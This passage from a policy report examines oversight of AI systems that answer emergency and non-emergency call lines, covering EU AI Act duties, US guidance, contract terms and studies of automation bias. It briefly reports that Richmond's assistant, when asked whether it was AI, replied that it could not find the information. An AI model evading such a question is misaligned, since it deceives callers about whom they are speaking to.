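The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. The centre must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A supervisor who can watch live transcripts but has to ask the vendor to stop the system would arguably lack the necessary authority.

The centre must also monitor the system following the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights even when staff follow those instructions, it must tell the provider and the national authority without undue delay, and suspend the system. After a serious incident, such as one that leads to a death, it must immediately inform first the provider and then the authority. Police deployers do not have to include sensitive operational data in these reports.

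A centre's duty to report a serious incident applies once it has identified one. If one of the invented centre's 10 missed emergencies ends in a death, and nobody connects the death with the closed call, the centre has nothing to report. Article 26 does not set a number of calls to review, so a centre that reviews very few might meet the wording of the law and never report a failure. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), presents the act as a framework for keeping control over AI, without rigid rules on its use. That flexibility lets a centre fit its checks to the calls it receives, but it also makes neglect hard to prove.

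The centre must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate most complaints but too short for some checks a supervisor would want. A centre that deletes everything after six months cannot replay a full year of real emergencies through a new version of the system, or compare one New Year's Eve with the next. The duty covers only logs that the centre controls, so if the vendor holds them, the centre needs a contract that gives it access.

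Public authorities must check that the system is in the EU's database of high-risk systems and may not use it if it is not listed. They must assess its effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. They must also tell callers when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

### Later dates and uncertain penalties

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. For systems on the Annex III list, they now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' page *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The reasons given in the regulation are late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies meant to supervise and assess these systems.

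Centres that already have a system may get longer to comply. The act generally exempts systems that were on the market before the deadline unless their design changes significantly. According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, on the legal blog datalawgy, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. A centre that installs a system in November 2027 might therefore get 32 months beyond the general deadline. Vendors may replace the language model several times in that period, and the centre could lose the extra time if a new model counts as a significant change in design.

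The Omnibus makes two other changes that affect supervisors. First, organisations that use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff understand it well enough, only to take measures that support this understanding. Second, they may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A centre could use such data to check whether its system serves some callers worse. The data probably isn't strictly necessary if reviewers can find the problem without it, for example by noting that the software asked a caller for an address four times.

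The maximum fine for most breaches by deployers is €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Agent Liability EU, an unofficial compliance guide. A public centre may face smaller fines or none, because the act lets each member state decide how far to fine its own authorities. The guide also notes that the EU's product liability rules can make a deployer liable for defective software if it has substantially modified the system. A centre that writes its own transfer rules should ask a lawyer whether they count as a substantial modification. It would be perverse for the law to discourage local corrections like those that fixed the errors in Craighead County and Halton.

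### What binds an American centre

Federal agencies have published advice on AI in 911 centres, but centres do not have to follow it. CISA (2025) describes AI as a "decision-support tool to assist personnel" and advises significant evaluation before a centre adopts it. That description fits software that prompts a call-taker, but not a system that closes calls on its own.

NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, bases its advice in *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025) on a symposium, four site visits and 14 interviews with 911 leaders. It lists the lack of national standards, rigid procurement and vendor lock-in as obstacles, mainly because they slow the adoption of AI, which the agency wants to speed up. Lock-in also makes oversight harder, because a centre that cannot easily change vendors has little leverage when it asks for error data.

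State rules are more likely to bind a centre, but Utah and Ohio wrote their review requirements with human call-takers in mind, and California's standard of answering 911 calls within 15 seconds measures only speed. A centre could meet any of these requirements without listening to the calls that its software closed.

Public-records law gives outsiders some ability to check AI intake systems. *Phoenix Police AI Call Triage Raises Governance Issues* (Sivesind, 2025) reports that a system from the vendor Versaterm has answered the Phoenix police non-emergency line since August 2025, and that its transcripts are public records, which the city can redact. A reporter or a bereaved family could request them, but they would need to know roughly which call they wanted, and the record would have to exist. Retention rules differ between states, so a centre should find out before launch how long it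 must keep the audio, transcript and system logs, and whether the rule also applies to the vendor's copies.

If someone dies after the system closes their call, state law and the contract will largely determine who pays. Many states protect public bodies and 911 staff from some lawsuits, and software contracts often cap what the vendor owes. A family could therefore have a strong case on the facts and still recover little. A centre's lawyers should work out how these protections would combine before launch.

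### The standard that APCO is writing

In October 2025 APCO, the professional association that co-wrote the quality assurance standard, announced a standard called *Best Practices for Artificial Intelligence Integration into the Emergency Communications Center*. The planned topics in the announcement include training, cybersecurity, ethical and legal questions, and the mental health of call-takers. Reviewing closed calls is not on the list, although it could come under "implementation considerations".

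A volunteer working group was to meet twice a month for 50 minutes. If it started in mid-November and kept to schedule, it would have met for about 18 hours by early October 2026. APCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* page reports that the group is full but gives no publication date for the standard. The standard is not among the three drafts APCO lists as open for public comment. A comment period normally lasts 45 days, and the group must then respond to every comment.

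The same page announces a partnership with GovWorx, whose software scores calls for Long Beach. Since June 2026, APCO and GovWorx have been building APCO's protocols into another GovWorx product. APCO also has a programme with an industry council to promote responsible use of AI. These ties do not show that the standard will be lenient, and the working group needs the knowledge of people who build such systems. But APCO should publish the members' employers so that readers can see how many work for companies whose products the standard would cover.

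NENA, the other co-author of the quality assurance standard, does not appear to have published an equivalent for AI. It does recommend telling callers who they are talking to, but a recommendation does not guarantee that centres will do so. Richmond, Virginia, has used an Amazon system on its non-emergency line since April 2025 without telling callers that it is AI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). When a reporter asked the assistant whether it was artificial intelligence, it replied that it could not readily find the information. A European centre whose system counted as high-risk would have to tell callers once the duties apply.

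### What the contract must secure

News reports about these contracts tend to give the price but not the terms, such as whether a supervisor can get a recording on the day of a failure. Phoenix's project cost $643,000. Richmond signed a contract for $46,000 and had spent more than $52,000 by July 2026, including running costs.

Richmond's contract is with CDW Government, a technology reseller that built the assistant on Amazon's call-centre service. CDW can warn the city about a change to an Amazon model only if Amazon has warned CDW. A city in this position should require the reseller to obtain the same promises from every company whose software handles the call.

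The table proposes minimum terms, based on the checks that a supervisor has to carry out.

| Subject | What the contract should require |
|---|---|
| Audio and logs | The centre can download every recording, transcript, timing and software version the same day, and keeps them when the contract ends. The vendor stores its copies for at least 13 months. |
| Changes | The vendor gives two weeks' notice of any change to the model, its instructions or the danger triggers, and keeps the old version available. |
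| Error data | The vendor supplies its test results by language and accent, and reports serious faults that other customers find in the same version. |
| Tests | The centre can make staged calls and replay recordings without asking, and can publish the results. |
| Incidents | The vendor responds within an hour, hands over its records the same day and explains the cause in writing within five working days. |
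| Suspension | A shift supervisor can send some or all calls to people immediately, and the centre pays no penalty. |

Two weeks' notice leaves time to replay 200 past emergency calls, which takes about 10 hours if each lasts three minutes. Because a vendor may sometimes need to repair a dangerous fault the same night, the contract can allow exceptions, provided that the vendor tells the shift supervisor and that staff test the change the next day.

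When many centres run the same version of a model, a fault found at one probably affects the rest, and the others cannot learn about it from their own calls until it harms a caller. Vendors may also resist sharing these faults with other customers, but they can remove names and still describe the fault. The supplier of the Ohio translation tool gave that centre no evaluation data, which a contract term requiring disclosure would have prevented.

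The right to test matters because even a few calls can reveal problems. Axios called Richmond's line five times. On one call, the assistant offered service in Spanish but transferred the reporter to a dispatcher who answered in English. On another, it seemed to disconnect before completing a transfer. A city employee could have found both problems in an afternoon. Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results, so the contract also has to permit publication.

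Payment terms can undermine the rest of the contract. A vendor paid for each closed call earns the same fee when the system closes an emergency call. A flat fee avoids this. A minimum monthly charge makes a supervisor hesitate to suspend the system, which the centre can avoid by paying nothing for days when a fault keeps the system off. The centre may also need to end the contract for reasons that are not the vendor's fault. Sivesind reports that Portland, Oregon, tested the same Versaterm product as Phoenix and gave it up because the city's own phone equipment was too old.

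Phoenix planned weekly reviews and formal evaluations after 30, 60 and 90 days. A centre could write such dates into the contract and withhold part of the payment until the system passes. Phoenix's evaluations were to cover call volume and satisfaction, but a caller whom the system has wrongly reassured may be satisfied at the time. At least one evaluation should be based on staged emergencies and a review of closed calls.

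### Binding rules or local choice

A contract protects callers only if the centre uses its rights, but the centre and the vendor both benefit from a high deflection rate, which the vendor can advertise and the centre can cite to justify the purchase. Callers have no part in the negotiation and cannot choose another centre. A small centre also has less bargaining power than San Diego County, and probably no lawyer who knows what to ask for. States therefore have good reason to set minimum duties.

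Some people in the industry also want more state involvement, though partly for other reasons. Jeremy DeMar, a regulatory affairs manager at the 911 supplier Intrado, warns in Telecompetitor that "patchwork deployment without coordinated state oversight" raises concerns about cybersecurity, compatibility between systems and compliance with federal standards. He was discussing new 911 technology in general. He does not list missed emergencies among these concerns, and a state could address all of them without anyone reviewing closed calls.

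One argument for local discretion is that the right response to a caller often depends on the place. Craighead County sends an officer to every car crash and other places do not, so a state rule on which calls software may close would be wrong for some of them. A uniform quota can also give false reassurance, as the 2% minimum does at small centres. Legislation is also slow, and the EU rules adopted in 2024 will not apply to these systems until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

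Delaying AI intake systems can also harm callers. In Los Angeles, staff answered only 57.43% of 911 calls within 15 seconds in 2024, according to a council motion cited in Hoodline's *L.A. 911 Left Ringing While City Flirts With AI Call Takers* (2026), an article written with AI assistance. The motion asked city officials to study options that included outside providers. If software freed enough call-takers to shorten those waits, a rule that delayed it for two years could lead to deaths. Richmond's dispatchers answered about 93% of emergency calls within 15 seconds in January 2026, compared with about 85% a year earlier. City officials credit the city's AI assistant with helping, but Axios does not report how much of the gain came from other changes, such as hiring.

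These arguments count against a state deciding how a centre should handle its calls, but they are not strong arguments against requiring centres to keep the recordings, tell callers that they are talking to software, review some closed calls and report missed emergencies. A state can impose these duties without knowing whether an officer should attend a minor crash, and they would require little of the invented centre beyond the review it ought to do anyway. On balance, states should make these duties binding and leave transfer rules and sample sizes to each centre.

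The reporting duty could end up punishing the centres that review their calls most thoroughly. If the state fined a centre for every missed emergency it reported, directors would have an incentive to review as little as the law allowed. The state should instead penalise centres that fail to review or report, and require each centre to publish how many closed calls it reviewed alongside how many failures it found.

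## Whether human review catches real failures

A law or contract can require a centre to review closed calls, but callers benefit only if reviewers recognise a failure and the centre acts on it. When the system in Craighead County sent people who had been in a crash to an online form, a dispatcher watching the live transcript could have stepped in before the driver hung up. A supervisor who read the record the next morning could still have rung the driver. Correcting the rule protected only later drivers. A centre may succeed at one of these tasks (stepping in, following up or correcting the rule) and fail at the others, and most of the experiments study people who have to decide immediately.

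### The Copenhagen trial

The best-known experiment in an emergency call centre ran in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019, years before centres used language models on calls. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics, and software analysed calls to 112, the European emergency number, as they answered them. Every second, it recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from the call so far. When the probability passed a threshold, the software randomly either alerted the dispatcher or only recorded the time. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician at once.

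The software processed 169,049 calls, about three quarters of those the centre received, and the server was too small to handle the rest. It flagged 5,847 calls as suspected cardiac arrests, of which the researchers randomised 5,242. After they removed false alarms, repeat calls and cases in which someone had already started resuscitation, 654 confirmed arrests remained.

| Result | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
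|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |

The difference in recognition could easily be due to chance. The last row shows that dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest only two seconds sooner than those whose alert stayed hidden. Yet across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of arrests, while dispatchers detected 77.5%. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests.

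The explanation is partly statistical. The main comparison included only cardiac arrests that the software detected, and dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of those. The researchers planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but even perfect recognition would have been a gain of only 9.5. The result is compatible with anything from a fall in recognition of about two points to a rise of about seven, so it does not show that alerts are useless.

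Dispatchers also had reasons to discount the alerts. More than four in five were false, so after several false alerts a dispatcher might well trust the caller over the tool. The tool also gave no explanation, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so dispatchers could not tell whether it had picked up something they had missed. Blomberg and colleagues concede that they should have trained the dispatchers more. Dispatchers missed 22 arrests even though the alert appeared on their main screen.

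The trial tested people who received alerts during a call, and every caller already had a trained person on the line. It is good evidence about live alerts like those in Hamilton County, but weaker evidence about a supervisor who audits closed calls. The supervisor can pause and replay the recording, but may have to listen to even more false alarms. At the invented centre, only one in 67 of the calls flagged by matching is a missed emergency.

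### What later trials and deployments found

Swedish dispatchers were more willing to take advice. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied cases where one ambulance became free while several low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients on screen and pressed a button, and the software randomly either marked the patient at highest risk or hid its ranking. Dispatchers chose the software's top patient 80.9% of the time when they could see the ranking and 54.0% when they could not.

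Over 1,245 such decisions, the first ambulance went to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs measured later, in 68.3% of cases with the ranking and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%. Dispatchers may have used the Swedish tool more than the Copenhagen alert because they consulted the tool themselves, whereas the alert interrupted them unasked.

The evidence for this benefit is fragile, however. The researchers stopped at 1,245 decisions instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them had to include the study in a doctoral thesis. They also acknowledge that the result can lose statistical significance when they rerun the procedure that fills in missing data. Some dispatchers may have tried again when the software hid its ranking.

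The tool also displayed a confidence level for each recommendation, but dispatchers took almost no notice of it. They followed 81.7% of high-confidence recommendations and 80.3% of low-confidence ones, although the high-confidence recommendations would have been right 78.5% of the time and the low-confidence ones 67.4%. A supervisor who relies on a confidence score to decide which calls to check could make a similar mistake.

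*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review by Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), describes two studies of deployed software that recognises cardiac arrest. In one, the software recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. In the other, it caught 84.5% of arrests, and the ones it missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who reported normal breathing, or language barriers. These can mislead human listeners too, so human review may not catch every arrest the software misses.

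### When people accept the machine's answer

Dispatchers in Copenhagen disregarded correct alerts. Automation bias is the opposite fault, a tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without checking. It is the greater danger in an audit because a supervisor who opens a closed call usually knows that the system marked it as finished.

Training does not remove automation bias. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.

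The effect of reading bad advice was probably larger than that. The scores cover all six cases, so if the planted errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the AI.

Evidence that looks reassuring can make people less careful. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when physicians were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they judged that none of the citations supported the AI's answer, and in only eight of 23 where they thought a citation did.

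The numbers are small, and the comparison was not randomised, because the physicians decided for themselves which citations were supportive. It still suggests a problem with the summaries that intake systems attach to calls. If a summary reads "caller confirmed no injuries" and quotes a line from the transcript, a reviewer may see no reason to play the recording, and so miss that the caller said something else.

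A long run of correct answers also builds trust. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A reviewer of closed calls at the invented centre would typically hear thousands of correctly handled calls before the first missed emergency.

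*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that withholding an AI system's uncertain predictions reduced harm overall but increased the number of cases that people missed. Review software that flags only the calls it is sure about could also lead supervisors to miss more problems if they assume that unflagged calls were fine.

Some evidence from real clinics points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot. A program that tried to tell the two sets apart did little better than guessing, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. The comparison does not show what they would have done with a wrong assessment, though. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026)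 criticises most experiments on overseeing AI for using artificial tasks, and says that researchers are only beginning to study how people do it at work.

### How much a later review finds

The closest parallel to a supervisor reading call reports is a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, which *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarises. Doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients in which the researchers had planted errors, and caught roughly a quarter to a third of the errors. They were about as good at noticing omissions as false statements.

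Many missed emergencies would be omissions, such as the system never asking whether anyone was hurt. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that language models checking clinical notes are much worse at detecting omissions than other errors, and none of the five kinds of remedy tested made detection good enough to use. Human review may therefore help most with omissions, even if the reviewer misses two in three.

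If reviewers at the invented centre recognised only 30% of the missed emergencies they heard, listening to all 50,000 closed calls would turn up three of the 10. A random sample of 13,000 calls would have a 56% chance of revealing at least one, instead of 95%. If reviewers found nothing in a sample of 1,000, there could still be about 500 missed emergencies a year, instead of 150.

Phone calls differ from drafted messages, and reviewers may notice a frightened caller's voice more easily than a wrong dose in a paragraph. A centre can plant failures among the calls it reviews, measure the share that reviewers catch, and divide its estimate of missed emergencies by that share to account for those they miss.

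*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated how US states and territories check food-benefit payments. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target. Adding ordinary review raised that to 25, because reviewers also found errors in unflagged cases. However, ordinary review is more useful for benefit payments than for closed calls, because payment errors are far more common than one in 5,000.

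### Failures that became public

The cases below show who tends to notice a fault. They include two tools that assist dispatchers, because researchers checked those against outside evidence.

| What failed | Who noticed | How long it took | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craighead County's system sent some crash callers to an online form | Dispatchers | Unknown, but early in its use | Administrators or the programmer corrected it |
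| Halton's system told the owner of a damaged car not to report the collision | An experienced call-taker | Unknown | The system asks more precise questions |
| Volusia County's system misheard some local street names | Staff who read the reports | Unknown | Staff correct the names |
| Grant County's system replied slowly when there was loud noise, and callers hung up | The centre's managers | Unknown | The centre was working on faster models in 2024 |
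| Richmond's assistant offered Spanish, then transferred the caller to a dispatcher who answered in English | A reporter making test calls | More than a year after launch | Unknown |
| An Ohio centre's translation tool could not recognise Nepali in Latin letters | Outside researchers | One test visit, but the age of the fault is unknown | The researchers recommended changes |
| Copenhagen's alert software missed 15% of cardiac arrests | Researchers who linked calls to a national register | A 16-month study | The researchers called for fewer false alerts and better training |

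In the accounts of intake systems, faults were found by staff and, in Richmond, by a reporter's test calls, but never by randomly sampling recordings. This is little evidence about random sampling, because a centre that found a fault that way might never mention it to a journalist.

The table is a biased sample of failures. A director can safely describe a wrong answer about a dented car to show that the centre keeps improving its system, but would probably talk to a lawyer before disclosing that the system had closed a call about a heart attack. The accounts also rarely include the date a fault began, so outsiders cannot work out how many callers it affected.

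Two of the seven cases came from researchers with no stake in the product's sales. Only the Copenhagen study produced a rate, which was possible because it had a list of cardiac arrests that did not depend on the software's output or the dispatcher's judgment at the time.

### Whether finding a failure prevents the next one

Correcting the software seems to work better than asking people to compensate for its flaws. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. The fair version reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), which published the findings.

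Each professional saw one decision at a time, but discrimination shows up only across many decisions. Similarly, a call reviewer who hears one Vietnamese caller get the wrong phone number may correct that call without suspecting that the same error happens to one in ten Vietnamese callers.

Even a sound rule may not change what staff do, as with the NHS 111 providers who sent repeat callers back to their GP practices. The published accounts of the intake faults in the table describe repairs but don't report how often the same error occurred before and after them.

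Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are unable to do the job those policies give them. He argues that the policies also do harm by creating a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt faulty algorithms and lets agencies and vendors escape responsibility for the results.

When residents ask whether it is safe to let software answer a non-emergency line, the director may reply, as Lake County's did, that a staff member checks its work. That answer could end the public argument even though nobody has asked how many calls the staff member checks or how many errors they catch. If a caller later dies, the agency can blame the reviewer for missing the call, and the vendor can point out that its contract left the checking to the agency.

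Green wants to replace this with "institutional oversight." An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could adopt the system. Peel's police would not have met that condition, because they launched their assistant while the board's AI policy was still a draft.

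In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) observes that keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, and argues that the assumption behind it needs much closer scrutiny.

One reply is that human oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites British child-welfare workers who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm, and drivers who took over from autonomous cars in time. The article accepts that people are often poor supervisors, and reports an experiment in which they did not learn to disregard bad recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It concludes that the law should require tests of human oversight, which is close to the first half of Green's proposal.

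Another reply is that approving each decision is only one kind of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes real-time oversight from systemic oversight and compliance oversight. Its example is a hiring system that transcribes some applicants badly. The person handling an application can ignore the software's evaluation, while those responsible for systemic oversight can stop the evaluation software and warn the other overseers. An emergency call centre could similarly have dispatchers watch live transcripts and a supervisor compare failures across thousands of calls. Much of the evidence on automation bias concerns tasks like the dispatcher's.

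Green's proposal also has a drawback if the existing service is poor. Without the software's ranking, the Swedish dispatchers chose the sickest patient only 62.5% of the time, not far above chance. A long approval process would have kept Snohomish County's misdirected emergency callers in the old queue.

Green is right that a policy does not show that its reviewers catch anything, and his argument is stronger for intake systems because there may be no human decision at all on a closed call. But the experiments show that people catch some errors, and a centre can measure how many. It would be reasonable to let a centre run a limited pilot without that figure, but to require it before the system takes calls day and night.

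### Why silence is weak evidence

For a missed emergency to become public, the caller or a relative first has to realise that the call should have led to help, which is unlikely if the patient died of an illness that might have killed them anyway. Someone at the centre then has to connect the death with a call that may have left no dispatch record. Finally, the family, the agency or a journalist has to publicise it.

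If each missed emergency has a 2% chance of becoming public, the invented centre, which misses 10 a year, would have no public cases in 82% of years. An outsider could hardly tell it from a centre that misses none.

The absence of public cases would be stronger evidence if it held across many centres. If 60 centres like this one went a year without a public case, the rule of three would put the highest plausible number of such cases at three. If each missed emergency had a 2% chance of becoming public, there could have been up to 150 of them, or two or three at each centre. But if only one in 1,000 became public, there could have been up to 3,000, or 50 at each centre. Nobody knows which chance of publicity is closer, so the absence of scandals cannot show whether human review catches real failures.

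In the medical literature, Lee and colleagues found 18 studies of AI in ambulance call-taking and dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026. As they describe them, none tests a deployed system that answers callers by itself. Such a test might exist elsewhere, because their search excluded conference papers and preprints and did not cover police lines. The New Orleans audit and the Nashville tests of LogiDebrief are not substitutes, because the New Orleans district examined its own, much simpler tool and the Nashville tests scored human call-takers.

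### How to measure the rate

English researchers have solved a similar problem for human call handlers. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* compared the ambulance service's classification of each call with the crew's or hospital's later diagnosis. The researchers counted a call as a false negative if the patient's heart had stopped before the crew arrived but the service had not dispatched the call as a cardiac arrest. They listened to the full recordings without knowing each call's category.

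A study of intake systems could follow the same plan. Researchers independent of the vendor and the centre would take every call the system answered over a year and link it to ambulance, hospital, police and death records for the following days. They would then listen to the calls that preceded a serious event, mixed with other calls, and judge whether the emergency already existed and whether the caller had given any sign of it. They should count a missed emergency even if the caller gave no sign, because a question from the system might have revealed it. They would also count separately the missed emergencies with clear signs, which the system should have caught.

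The linking would be easiest in a country like Denmark, where the Copenhagen researchers matched calls to the cardiac arrest register by personal identification number. An American centre usually has only a telephone number and a location. In either country, the study would need many calls. If researchers found 10 missed emergencies in a year at the invented centre, its true yearly average could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18. If they found 100 across ten such centres, the range would narrow to 8 to 12 per centre.

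Researchers could first estimate the software's miss rate before launch, without putting any caller at risk, by hiding its alerts as in Copenhagen. Call-takers would answer the non-emergency line as usual while the intake software processed the same audio and recorded whether it would have transferred the call. Researchers would then compare its choices with the emergencies that call-takers found. However, this would test only how well the software recognises danger in answers to a human's questions. When handling calls itself, the software might ask worse questions or lose callers who dislike talking to a machine.

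To find out whether callers are better off than in the old queue, researchers would have to assign calls at random to the software or to a person and compare how many emergencies got urgent help in time. If 1% of emergencies don't get urgent help in time in the old queue and 0.5% don't with the software, a trial would need about 4,700 emergencies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The invented centre receives 2,000 emergencies a year on its non-emergency line, so it would need almost five years to complete the trial, but five centres of that size could finish in one year.
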